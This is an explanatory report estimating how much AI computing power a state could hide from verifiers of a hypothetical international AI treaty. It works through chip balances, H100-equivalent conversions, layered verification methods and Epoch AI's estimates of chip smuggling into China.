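# How Much AI Compute a State Could Hide from Layered Verification

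## What is being estimated, and in what units

Hidden AI compute is computing power that a state keeps for building AI systems and does not report to the inspectors of an international agreement. To train a model, a developer adjusts it to fit a large body of data. This takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and the largest models occupy thousands of specialised processors for weeks or months. A treaty could limit training by setting a compute threshold, a number of operations or processors above which it forbids, licenses or monitors the work. The threshold is useful only if the parties can tell when somebody secretly crosses it, which depends on how many processors a determined government could hide.

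No treaty limiting training compute is known to be in force as of December 2026, so the estimates concern a hypothetical agreement. Analysts draw on decades of experience with secret facilities in nuclear arms control, and on records of AI chips smuggled in breach of US export controls. The smuggling records are an imperfect guide because a chip that a Chinese firm bought illegally under US law is not necessarily one that China would hide from a treaty. The firm may be running it in a publicly known data centre.

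### Why a treaty would count chips

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models, and Nvidia's H100 is the usual unit of comparison. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) explains the basic reason for monitoring these chips. Harmful and useful models train on the same hardware, so an outsider learns little from looking at the building. But both kinds of model need large quantities of specialised chips, which leave a physical and logistical trail from the few plants that can make them. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips at the 14-nanometre scale or finer, which efficient training needs.

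Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, considered accounting for electricity or algorithms but preferred chips, because electricity has so many other uses and code and data take up so little room. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, compared chips with data centres and also preferred chips. At the time, more than 80% of data-centre power went to work other than AI, so inspectors who started from buildings would spend much of their time in data centres without any AI chips, including some that run classified government networks.

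Chip counts can be incomplete. Manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, and Shavit doubted that governments could locate them all. The definition of an AI chip also changes. Scher and Thiergart take theirs from the US export controls, whose criteria the government has already had to revise, and they warn that pooled gaming processors might someday do the work of AI chips.

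### How the question developed

Shavit's scheme has three parts. Firmware on each chip would save, at random moments, a snapshot of whatever piece of a model sat in the chip's memory. The owner would keep a record of every training run, against which inspectors could check the snapshots. And governments would maintain a directory of who owns each chip, from the factory onward, so that inspectors could draw a random sample. The number of chips to draw in each monitoring period, s, follows from

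s ≥ (T_m / T) × ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q), where q = (N / C) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m))

Here C is the number of chips the owner has, N the number a forbidden run would need, and T the length of that run in days. T_m is the number of days within which inspectors want to catch the run, f the average number of snapshots per chip per day, and p the probability of catching it that they aim for. q is the chance that a randomly drawn chip carries an incriminating snapshot. For an owner with 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculated that inspectors would need about 24,300 inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and about 60 a year for a run 400 times larger.

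Those inspections cover only chips in the directory, so a training run on chips that never entered it cannot turn up in the sample, however large s is. Shavit acknowledged that untracked chips set a minimum size for the training runs that the scheme can verify. Later estimates of hidden compute are, in effect, attempts to establish that minimum.

In the same year, Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gave a historical reason to worry about the floor. Baker found no state that had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared plant under the comprehensive safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but those safeguards repeatedly failed to find undeclared plants. For AI chips, Baker described two ways to detect a violation. Verifiers can try to catch chips on their way to an undeclared site, whether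 the chips were secretly produced or diverted from a legitimate supply chain or declared site. Or they can try to find the chips once they are stored or running there. Doing both gives verifiers a second chance to detect the same violation.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) then catalogued ten methods and sorted them by whose cooperation they require. Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence need little or no cooperation from the suspected state. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need its consent. Chips that report their own location or use need the manufacturers' cooperation. For each method, the paper gave a precedent and a way a state might evade it. Scher and Thiergart published a longer catalogue in November 2024, and Baker and colleagues published another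 in July 2025.

Numerical estimates came later, beginning with smuggling. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025), a notice from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, extended the estimate through the end of 2025. Estimates of the total compute a state could withhold from a treaty followed in 2026.

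### What each layer of monitoring looks at

Layered verification means using several partly independent checks, so that a violator has to evade all of them. For the narrower problem of hidden chips, the checks fall into five groups.

| Layer | What verifiers examine | What they hope to find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Factory output, sales, customs records, serial numbers at declared sites | Chips missing from the accounts | Older chips with no paper trail |
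| Energy use | Grid data, power meters, heat in infrared images | Demand that a site's stated purpose does not explain | Small sites look like much else |
| Construction | Satellite images, orders for cooling and electrical equipment | New or altered buildings that could house chips | Existing buildings may serve |
| Personnel | Whistleblower reports, interviews | Projects that staff know about | Small, carefully vetted teams |
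| Intelligence | Human sources, intercepted communications, cyber operations | Any of the above | Hard to show to third parties |

The supply layer can work from a mismatch in trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* treats this gap as consistent with smuggling. The gap does not prove smuggling, since two customs offices' figures can differ for more ordinary reasons.

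Monitoring energy use and construction works better for finding large sites than small ones. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and think this is too little to reveal a site. Intelligence has the strongest record. Baker counted four states in which the IAEA investigated what proved to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In three of them, Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency acted mainly or entirely on tips from national intelligence services. In the fourth, Iraq, inspectors had exceptional powers after the Gulf War.

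Baker and colleagues use the word "layer" more strictly, for a set of mechanisms that could verify compliance on its own. They describe six:

1. security features inside the AI chips, such as firmware that logs what a chip has done;
2. network taps, which record the data passing between chips;
3. analog sensors, which measure such things as power draw and let analysts test whether the declared work accounts for it;
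4. whistleblower programmes;
5. interviews of personnel;
6. national intelligence activities.

Each of the six has to cover four tasks. Verifiers must establish that chips are being used as declared, that those uses obey the rules, that nobody is doing undeclared work on declared chips, and that there are no large hidden collections of chips. A rational violator would exploit the task verifiers perform worst, so the regime detects violations about as well as it performs that task. Estimates of hidden compute concern the last task, since hidden compute is compute that a state has not declared, or reported, to the verifiers.

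Baker and colleagues class satellite images and searches for undeclared sites as supplements to the six layers, because a state could evade them even if verifiers used them well, though the effort may expose it to informants. The six layers are also not equally ready for use. A state could probably circumvent the technical ones until much more research and testing is done. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start at short notice, but how much they would reveal is uncertain.

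How independent the layers are matters as much as how good each one is. Suppose three layers would each miss a given project half the time. If their failures are unrelated, the project escapes all three one time in eight. If any well-run deception that defeats one layer also defeats the other two, the project escapes half the time.

### Stockpile, facility and training run

A figure for "hidden compute" may refer to a stockpile, a facility or a training run, and the three can differ by a factor of twenty or more. The hidden stockpile is all the AI chips the state holds but has not declared, including those still in crates. The largest hidden facility is measured by the number of chips at that one secret site. The largest hidden training run is measured by the most operations the state can use to train a single model without the verifiers finding out.

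Scher and Thiergart give an example in which the stockpile, the largest facility and the largest training run differ in size. A state spreads the 100,000 H100s needed for a forbidden run evenly over 20 data centres, so its stockpile is 100,000 chips and its largest facility holds 5,000. The size of the largest run depends on how well the state can train one model across several sites, which is called distributed training. The run could use nearly the whole stockpile if this works well, but would be little bigger than one site can manage if it works badly. Scher and Thiergart expect it to work well enough for a government. They suppose, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that splitting the run costs 30% more than training in one place, which a state set on cheating could afford. An analyst who rules out any secret building above 10 megawatts has therefore limited only the size of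 the largest facility.

The state can also make the run larger than its hidden chips alone would allow by doing some of the work, unreported, on declared chips. Baker and colleagues note that small violations of different kinds can add up to a large one.

### From chips to training compute

FLOP counts the arithmetic operations in a training run (the letters stand for floating-point operations), and FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware performs them. The conversion from chips is a single multiplication:

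training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak rate that a real run achieves. It stays below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Shavit takes the H100's peak as 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, a common number format for training. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, one chip running for 100 days (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) delivers 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Nvidia rates the peak slightly lower, at 0.989 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which gives 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP.

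On that basis, one of the 5,000-chip sites can perform 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, and all 100,000 chips can perform 3.4 × 10^26. If the 30% penalty for splitting the work means that it takes 30% more chip time, the total falls to about 2.6 × 10^26.

The size of the run is proportional to each term in the formula, so a state that can keep its secret for 200 days instead of 100 can double the run with the same chips. Shavit assumed 100% utilisation, which is a cautious choice for planning inspections because it gives the fewest chips a forbidden run could need, and so the hardest case to catch. Training GPT-3 takes 3,640 chip-days in that table, but would take 9,100 at 40% utilisation.

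States own many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI's smuggling report compares chips by dense 8-bit operations per second, where "dense" excludes the speed some hardware gains by skipping zeros. By this measure, 400 of Nvidia's older A100s equal 126 H100e. Other analysts may compare chips at 16 bits. The two methods agree for any chip that, like the H100, runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. A chip that runs no faster at 8 bits counts for half as many H100e on Epoch AI's measure as on a 16-bit one. A reader who mistakenly puts the H100's 8-bit peak into the formula will also get a training run twice as large as the 16-bit calculation gives.

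A raw chip count can differ greatly from its equivalent in H100e. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the export controls, and values them at about 224,000 H100e. It also cautions that the unit suits training better than inference, the running of finished models, where the H20 is arguably stronger than the H100. The unit is therefore adequate for a treaty on training but would mislead anyone trying to limit how many copies of a model a state could run.

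Any total also needs a date. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has been doubling every nine months, so a stockpile that is alarming one year can be a small share of the world's supply two years later.

### Upper bounds and best guesses

Estimates usually start with the chip balance, which is the number of chips produced minus those traced to known owners or sites and those retired. An upper bound assumes the suspected state has all of these unaccounted-for chips and that they all work. This is nearly always too high, since some of the remainder will be in other countries or will reflect poor records. A best guess before detection is the amount of hardware the state would probably have managed to collect and put to use, given the cost and the losses on the way, without yet considering whether anybody would notice.

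A best guess after detection also accounts for the detection probability, the chance that verifiers discover a hidden project of a given size within a given time. In an invented example, verifiers think a state is equally likely to be hiding 10,000 chips or 200,000, so their average expectation is 105,000. They estimate that two years of monitoring would expose the small project with probability 20% and the large one with probability 80%. If they find nothing in those two years, the probability of the small project rises to 80%, that of the large one falls to 20%, and the average falls to 48,000 chips. The upper bound is still 200,000. Each of these three figures correctly answers a different question, and any of them could appear in a headline.

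Smuggling estimates also depend on a detection rate, but they use it differently. Epoch AI starts with the nearly 300,000 H100e in cases that prosecutors and journalists have reported, then scales up to account for the cases they missed, which contributes to its median estimate of 660,000. A lower assumed detection rate implies more smuggling. In a treaty estimate, a low detection rate also leaves room for more hidden chips, but the analyst has no reported cases to scale up and has to reason from their absence.

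To build an estimate, an analyst fixes a date and a unit, draws up the chip balance, and accounts for smuggled chips, with an allowance for those nobody detected. The analyst then estimates how many of the missing chips the state could house, power and cool without attracting notice, and reduces the result for the chance that leaks or intelligence would expose the project over its lifetime. The formula then converts chips into a training run, on one site or several. Finally, the analyst adjusts for algorithmic efficiency, because a given capability requires less compute as methods improve, and compares the result with the treaty's threshold.

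## Counting the chips that records do not account for

A chip balance subtracts traced and retired chips from the number produced. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives the figures for a global balance, using Epoch AI's data on production and ownership.

| Line of the balance | Millions |
|---|---|
| Produced | 20.2 |
| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 |
| Retired | nothing subtracted |
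| Left over | 4.5 |
| Part attributed to China | 1.12 |
| Part attributed to other owners | 3.36 |

The two parts add up to 4.48 million, which rounds to 4.5 million. The "other owners" are smaller companies that analysts can name and owners that nobody has identified.

Leaving out retirements makes the remainder too large, though probably not by much, because old chips are few and slow compared with those sold since. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware at $11.3 billion in its fiscal year 2023 and $102.3 billion two years later. A treaty would have to be stricter about retirements. If a state reports scrapping 20,000 chips and no inspector watched, subtracting them from the balance could leave out chips the state still has.

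### Chips or H100-equivalents

Koopmanschap and Barten call the 20.2 million "chips", but the figures only make sense as H100-equivalents (H100e). Their figure for China is 1.12 million, which is less than the 1.5 million H20s in ChinaTalk's estimate, even without Huawei's chips or the other models that Nvidia sold there. Those H20s equal 224,000 H100e, which is well within the 1.12 million. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* also gives about 20 million H100e for cumulative chip sales at the end of 2025.

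With newer hardware, the H100e figure is larger than the chip count. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e, or 2.5 each. An H20 counts as only about 0.15 H100e, so a million missing H100e could be 400,000 recent TPUs or nearly 7 million H20s. A balance should include both figures, because inspectors searching warehouses need the chip count, while applying a treaty's compute threshold requires the H100e total.

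The total is also a year old. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* reports that Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, about 65.5% of the total for the companies it covers, so the whole market was about 4.5 million. If sales kept to Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time (about 2.5-fold growth a year), the first three quarters of 2026 added about 22 million H100e and brought the cumulative total to about 42 million.

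That extrapolation fits other recent figures. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* put the American stock at more than 30 million H100e in October 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* attributes 72% of the computing power added since 2022 to the United States. Dividing 30 million by 72% again gives a total of about 42 million. This agreement is limited confirmation, since ChinaTalk may have started from Epoch AI's data. If owners outside China whom Epoch AI does not list still hold 17% of the total, as they did at the end of 2025, their holdings have grown from 3.36 million H100e to about 7 million.

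### What it means to trace a chip

Epoch AI estimates chip sales to each customer rather than tracking individual chips. For Nvidia, whose chips make up most of the world's AI compute, it first estimates total sales from revenue and typical prices, then divides them among customers. To divide them, it starts with Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Estimates from Bloomberg and from Omdia, a market research firm, help split that half among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch AI then compares the result with what each company says it spent on equipment and buildings.

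Small judgements in this procedure can shift a lot of hardware from one company's estimate to another's. For 2025, Epoch AI raised Amazon's share by one percentage point and lowered Google's by one because it found one analyst's estimate more informative than the others. One percentage point of Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 is equivalent to about 30,000 H100s, enough for six of the 5,000-chip sites in Scher and Thiergart's example.

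Epoch AI also has to correct for discounts. The largest customers pay perhaps 5% to 10% less per chip, so their share of the chips is larger than their share of the revenue. If h is their share of the market and d the discount, they receive

(1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

times as many chips as the average price would imply. With h at 50%, the factor lies between about 1.03 and 1.06. These customers own around 60% of Nvidia's computing power. If Nvidia accounts for two-thirds of the 20.2 million, the choice between 1.03 and 1.06 shifts more than 200,000 H100e between "traced" and "other".

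None of this is a flaw for the data's intended purpose, which is to describe who controls AI computing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* states that it tracks ownership rather than use, so a chip that OpenAI rents from Microsoft counts as Microsoft's. The data also do not show which country a company's chips are in.

Tracing chips to buildings is much harder than tracing them to companies. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing 15% of the 20.2 million, or about 3 million. That leaves about 17 million unaccounted for, almost four times the 4.5 million. This comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because Epoch AI was only looking for large sites it could verify from public sources, and under a treaty most owners would presumably declare where their chips are. But somebody would have to check those declarations, and public data cover only about 15% of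 the chips.

### From 4.5 million to about a million

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the 4.5 million "can likely also be traced", which would leave on the order of a million. They do not calculate this figure, and reaching it would require finding named owners for about 3.5 million H100e. Elsewhere in the paper, they estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

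Their expectation is reasonable, given who the other owners are. Epoch AI thinks that neoclouds, the dozens of smaller companies that rent out AI chips, may own most of the Nvidia hardware it has not assigned to an owner. Another part went to projects that governments promote as "sovereign AI", which brought in 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Nvidia says the main customers are in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. Tesla has disclosed 120,000 H100e. Most of these owners would have no reason to hide anything from a treaty's verifiers. The exception is the owners of smuggled chips, which total somewhere between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e. Epoch AI believes most of these chips passed through server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies.

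An analyst could instead assume that no non-Chinese owner is hiding chips and count everything attributed to "China" as unaccounted for, since it is listed without a company or address. This gives 1.12 million H100e, the same order of magnitude as the other figure. The method suits a treaty in which China is the suspected party, but the match between the two figures is a coincidence.

Koopmanschap and Barten use the million missing chips as an approximate upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster, because such a cluster cannot contain more chips than are unaccounted for. The bound is generous, since a cluster would reach it only if all the missing chips were at one site. They consider even a facility of 100,000 H100e difficult to conceal.

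An owner missing from the records is usually just little known. A Dutch cloud company with 3,000 chips may be in the "other" line only because no analyst has written about it, and it would disclose its address on the first day of a treaty. Counting its chips towards a hidden cluster makes the bound too high.

More seriously, the bound can also be too low, because known owners can divert chips. Epoch AI cites an allegation that Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia. If the owners of the 15.7 million traced H100e lost or diverted 5% of them, another 785,000 would be available to hide. The bound is almost useless for the United States, because most of the traced chips belong to American companies. An American government that wanted a secret cluster could get the hardware from those companies, and the 4.5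 million would not change. An upper bound for any state has to include the chips of owners that the state can compel or persuade.

Delays between sale and operation also make the balance less certain. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* assumes that chips start operating one quarter after they are sold, and so estimates that 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running. The other 4 million are nearly as many as the whole unexplained remainder. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server assembler, and the finished machine may reach its owner weeks or months later. The ownership figures also exclude Nvidia's unsold stock, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. A treaty would need to specify who is responsible for a chip at each stage from manufacture to operation, because otherwise a diverted shipment could be mistaken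 for a late one.

### Why production is easier to watch than use

AI chips are made in very few factories but may end up in any of thousands of buildings. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic, the part of an AI chip that does the arithmetic. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging (CoWoS) that joins the logic to high-bandwidth memory. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make this memory. The Dutch firm ASML makes all of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

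Koopmanschap and Barten think this concentration makes it technically possible to control new chips. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. States would normally refuse to transfer chips or chipmaking equipment outside the system, and any chip factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop production. Because so few plants make AI chips, governments could halt production entirely as a last resort. They do not address legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which might well be harder to overcome than the technical problems. Taiwan, for example, would have to let foreign inspectors into the industry its economy depends on most.

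If the controls worked, verifiers would need to search only for chips that already existed when the treaty began. The balance would then be an opening inventory plus well-documented additions.

Concentration also lets verifiers check chip counts at several points in the supply chain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) presents a dataset on chip designers' use of logic wafers from TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre processes, CoWoS packaging wafers, and high-bandwidth memory. Suppose a packaging plant reports a million chips but memory makers have shipped it enough memory for 1.2 million. Either the plant has the extra memory in stock or 200,000 chips are missing from its report. To conceal those chips, the plant would need help from memory companies based in South Korea and the United States.

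At present the check runs from chips to components. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes starting from estimated chip sales, calculating how many components they imply, and comparing the result with industry estimates of supply. This can expose a bad sales estimate but would not reliably expose a lie, since the industry estimates may rest on the same companies' statements. Treaty verifiers would want the component makers' own shipping records.

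Customs records provide another way to count chips. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's import data, explains that nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so trade records can show where they go next.

### Where production can escape the count

A declared fab could under-report its output, for instance by recording good chips as defective. Component counts make this risky for TSMC, which depends on outside suppliers and has customers who know what they ordered. A fab whose suppliers and customers all answer to the same government would be much harder to check.

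A fab's records can also show the right number of chips but the wrong customer. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* discusses a US export rule that, among other things, closes loopholes through which Chinese companies had AI chips made at TSMC, Samsung and elsewhere. It describes the rule as the second time Washington has closed the TSMC route. Inspectors at a fab therefore need to know whose design is on each wafer as well as how many wafers there are.

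Secret fabs are a smaller worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can covertly build a fab able to make frontier AI chips, because such fabs are too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for some years. It becomes less true if a treaty's threshold falls so low that a few weaker chips are enough to violate it. Even then, they argue, the fab would be bigger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied, so the search for data centres would fail before the search for fabs.

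China's own chip industry is harder to dismiss, because it needs no secret plant. ASML's monopoly on EUV machines helps less here, because China's fabs can use immersion lithography, an older method. *The Lithography Lever* reports that China imported about 90 immersion systems a year in 2024–25, nearly two-thirds of ASML's exports of the type. The podcast's introduction claims that at this rate China could approach or reach parity with the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade. That forecast comes from people arguing for an export ban, but the machines are already in fabs that can make both ordinary chips and AI chips. But 90 large machines a year from one supplier are easy to count. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chipmaking equipment alongside the chips, and for China this may be the best available check on what its fabs report.

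Huawei is the only Chinese designer in Epoch AI's production data, and its output is less well known than Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates it from analysts' figures and press reports, and assumes that Huawei sold everything it made, which it acknowledges may be wrong. Voronoi gives Huawei 132,000 H100e for the last quarter of 2025, about 3% of the world total. A 50% error in that figure would barely change the global balance, but it would amount to 66,000 H100e in three months, all of it in China, the subject of many of the published estimates. The data also leave out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, although Epoch AI says these are far fewer than Google's and Amazon's.

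### Chips made before tracking began

Epoch AI's ownership figures begin in the first quarter of 2022. How much this matters depends on what counts as an AI chip. The *Compute Forecast* from the AI 2027 forecasting project includes any chip at least a quarter as efficient as an H100, a threshold just low enough to include the A100, Nvidia's best chip in 2021. Relatively little hardware from before 2022 meets that threshold. Some of what does is in China, whose companies probably bought between 10% and 20% of all A100s before US export controls began in 2022.

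Under a treaty, tracking begins when inspectors start recording serial numbers, and all chips made earlier belong to the opening inventory. Nuclear safeguards have the same structure. According to Baker, states must declare the amount and location of all nuclear material on their territory. Inspectors then verify the accounts by measuring material on site, checking the layout of plants and keeping them under surveillance. These methods can show that declared material has gone missing, but not that a state left material out of its first declaration. This is consistent with the older safeguards' record of failing to detect undeclared plants.

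The IAEA's stronger system, under agreements called Additional Protocols, makes it politically much easier to inspect a suspect site. Baker knew of no major failure under it as of 2023. This record is encouraging but limited, because states are known to have attempted few serious violations while the strongest systems were in place.

Verifiers of AI chips would have one advantage over nuclear inspectors, because much of China's stock came from foreign companies that have their own sales records. If China's opening declaration listed too few H20s, it would conflict with Nvidia's records. But for Huawei's chips, China itself would hold the main records.

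Baker also recommends building a limited verification system early and strengthening it later, since each of the strongest nuclear systems grew out of a weaker one. The growth of chip sales makes an early start more urgent. When sales rise 2.5-fold a year, each year's sales are about one and a half times those of all previous years combined, so registering new chips one year sooner would leave an untracked stock 60% smaller. If sales kept growing at that rate after registration began, the untracked chips would soon be a small share of the total. But a treaty that restricts AI may also slow chip production, in which case they would remain a large share for years.

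### How well anyone knows China's total

The published totals for China differ mainly because they count different things.

| Estimate | What it covers | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ownership data | Official Nvidia and AMD sales, Huawei chips; no smuggling | 1.12 million |
| ChinaTalk, supply and demand methods | Legal, smuggled and domestic chips, plus chips rented abroad | 2.8 million |
| ChinaTalk, October 2026 | Chinese-designed chips in China | about 1 million |
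| ChinaTalk, October 2026 | Chips that China can rent in other countries | almost 1 million |
| Epoch AI, import data | Chips that ended up in China since 2022, domestic ones included | about 10% of the world total |

ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million is the most carefully tested of these estimates. One author added up every source of supply while another calculated how much hardware China would need to train and run its models, and they compared results only at the end. They are still confident only to within an order of magnitude, which they attribute mainly to the secrecy of smuggling and the lack of data on rented computing.

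A treaty estimate should count rented chips separately, because they are in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, whose own declarations should include them. ChinaTalk estimates that they make up two-fifths of China's supply. Subtracting them from the total of 2.8 million H100e leaves roughly 1.7 million that China could physically withhold.

Epoch AI's import data suggest a higher figure. Ten percent of 20.2 million would be 2 million, compared with 1.12 million in the ownership data. The periods do not match exactly, and the import figures may include smuggled chips that the ownership figures miss. According to the news report on the import data, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. The average chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere, so a hidden cluster there would need more chips, and probably more space and electricity, for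 the same computing power.

Less is known about where the chips are. Epoch AI's data on individual computing clusters covered only 10% to 20% of China's computing power between the end of 2020 and the end of 2024, and that percentage depends on an estimate by IDC, a market research firm. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used the data to compare countries and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

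IDC and governments usually report computing capacity as a national total in operations per second, which does not help an inspector find chips. One exaFLOP/s, or 10^18 operations per second, is about 1,000 H100e at 16-bit precision and about half that at 8-bit.

Suppose China has 1.7 million H100e on its territory and declares 1.5 million. The undeclared 200,000 would be enough for a training run of about 7 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation. Nobody could detect the shortfall from these national totals, because they differ from one another by far more than 200,000.

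## Estimating smuggling and its undetected share

Smuggled chips are the least documented part of China's AI chip stock, because the manufacturer's records list them in another country. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's. At the top of the interval, smugglers would have supplied most of China's computing power. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

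Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It estimated the number of chips diverted from legitimate supply chains and, separately, the number resold inside China. A smuggled chip has to go through both stages, so the two estimates should be about the same.

### Scaling up the known cases

Epoch AI listed twelve diversion cases alleged by prosecutors or journalists. The smallest involved a college student with six chips. Together, the twelve cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two of them, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of that computing power.

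In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a California server maker, and two associates with diverting about $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth reaching China, in April and May 2025, but it also alleges that most of the front company's servers ended up there. Epoch AI therefore uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for the diverted amount.

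Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so, equivalent to about 111,000 H100e, are unaccounted for. Some or all of them may be in warehouses that nobody visited, so the model uses a range of zero to 50,000 for the number that reached China.

The model also depends on the detection rate, the share of all diverted chips that has been discovered, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI chose a median of about 25%, guided by detection rates for other financial crimes (25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud). It expects investigators to detect a larger share of diverted chips than of some other illicit goods, because catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier shipments. Epoch AI's main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, but a footnote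 gives 10% to 60%.

| Assumed detection rate | Alleged total (282,000 H100e) divided by the rate | Discounted total (153,000 H100e) divided by the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 260,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

Dividing the alleged total by 25% gives 1.1 million H100e, about twice the median of 530,000 from Epoch AI's simulation of the diversion route (90% interval 180,000 to 1.6 million). The simulation's figure is lower because it discounts the allegations. At the midpoints of its ranges, it counts about 106,000 of the 141,000 H100e alleged for Supermicro and about 55,000 of the 111,000 alleged for Megaspeed. The other ten cases add 30,000, for a total of 191,000. Adjusting for the assumed accuracy of reports, about 80% (90% interval 61% to 94%), reduces the total to about 153,000.

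Dividing 153,000 by 25% gives a result about 15% above the simulated median. The two differ because the simulation repeatedly draws random values for every input. The simulated interval is so wide because the estimate depends heavily on the detection rate. In the simple division, changing that rate alone from 80% to 10% moves the result from 190,000 to 1.5 million, which is nearly the whole simulated interval. The discrepancy between the text and the footnote matters less, since it affects only the low end. It is unclear from the published results which range the simulation used, because doubts about the individual cases could also have pulled the low end down to 180,000.

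Applying one detection rate to every case is questionable. At 25%, the Supermicro case implies that undiscovered schemes moved three times as much hardware as it did. A $2.5 billion scheme involves more people and paperwork than a student with six chips, so investigators may already have found most of the large schemes. If so, the true total is well below the median estimate.

### Counting sellers inside China

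Selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, so sellers advertise. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores and spoke to 11. Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, when reporters published fewer counts. It assumes each sells 204 to 12,000 chips a year. For the months in 2025 when the United States blocked sales of the H20, it raises the upper limit to 40,000 a year, because one seller reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips in that period.

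The geometric midpoints of the 2024 ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller, or 118,000 chips. Some buyers bypass the resale market by importing chips through their own shell companies. Epoch AI estimates that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through the market, and dividing by 0.82 gives a total of 144,000. A full simulation tends to give a higher total because one very large seller can add tens of thousands of chips, far more than a very small seller can subtract. For both years together, the resale-based estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

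The evidence for sales volumes is weak. Sellers have reason to exaggerate their stock, and two shops may be offering the same chips. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings for controlled chips. The quantities offered implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS thinks this figure is probably unreliable.

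Epoch AI combines the two routes by averaging simulated values from each, giving more weight to diversion because indictments include specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000, while a weighted average of the two medians would be below 615,000. The combined median is higher because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and a high value from either route pulls the average up.

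Averaging also narrows the interval, raising its low end from about 200,000 for the separate routes to 290,000. This is justified only to the extent that errors in the two routes are unrelated, and the routes share some evidence. Five of the twelve diversion cases are also resale cases, and some of the servers that the Financial Times found on sale in 2025 may have come from the Supermicro scheme. A range of roughly 200,000 to 2 million would be better for an analyst who doubts that the routes are independent.

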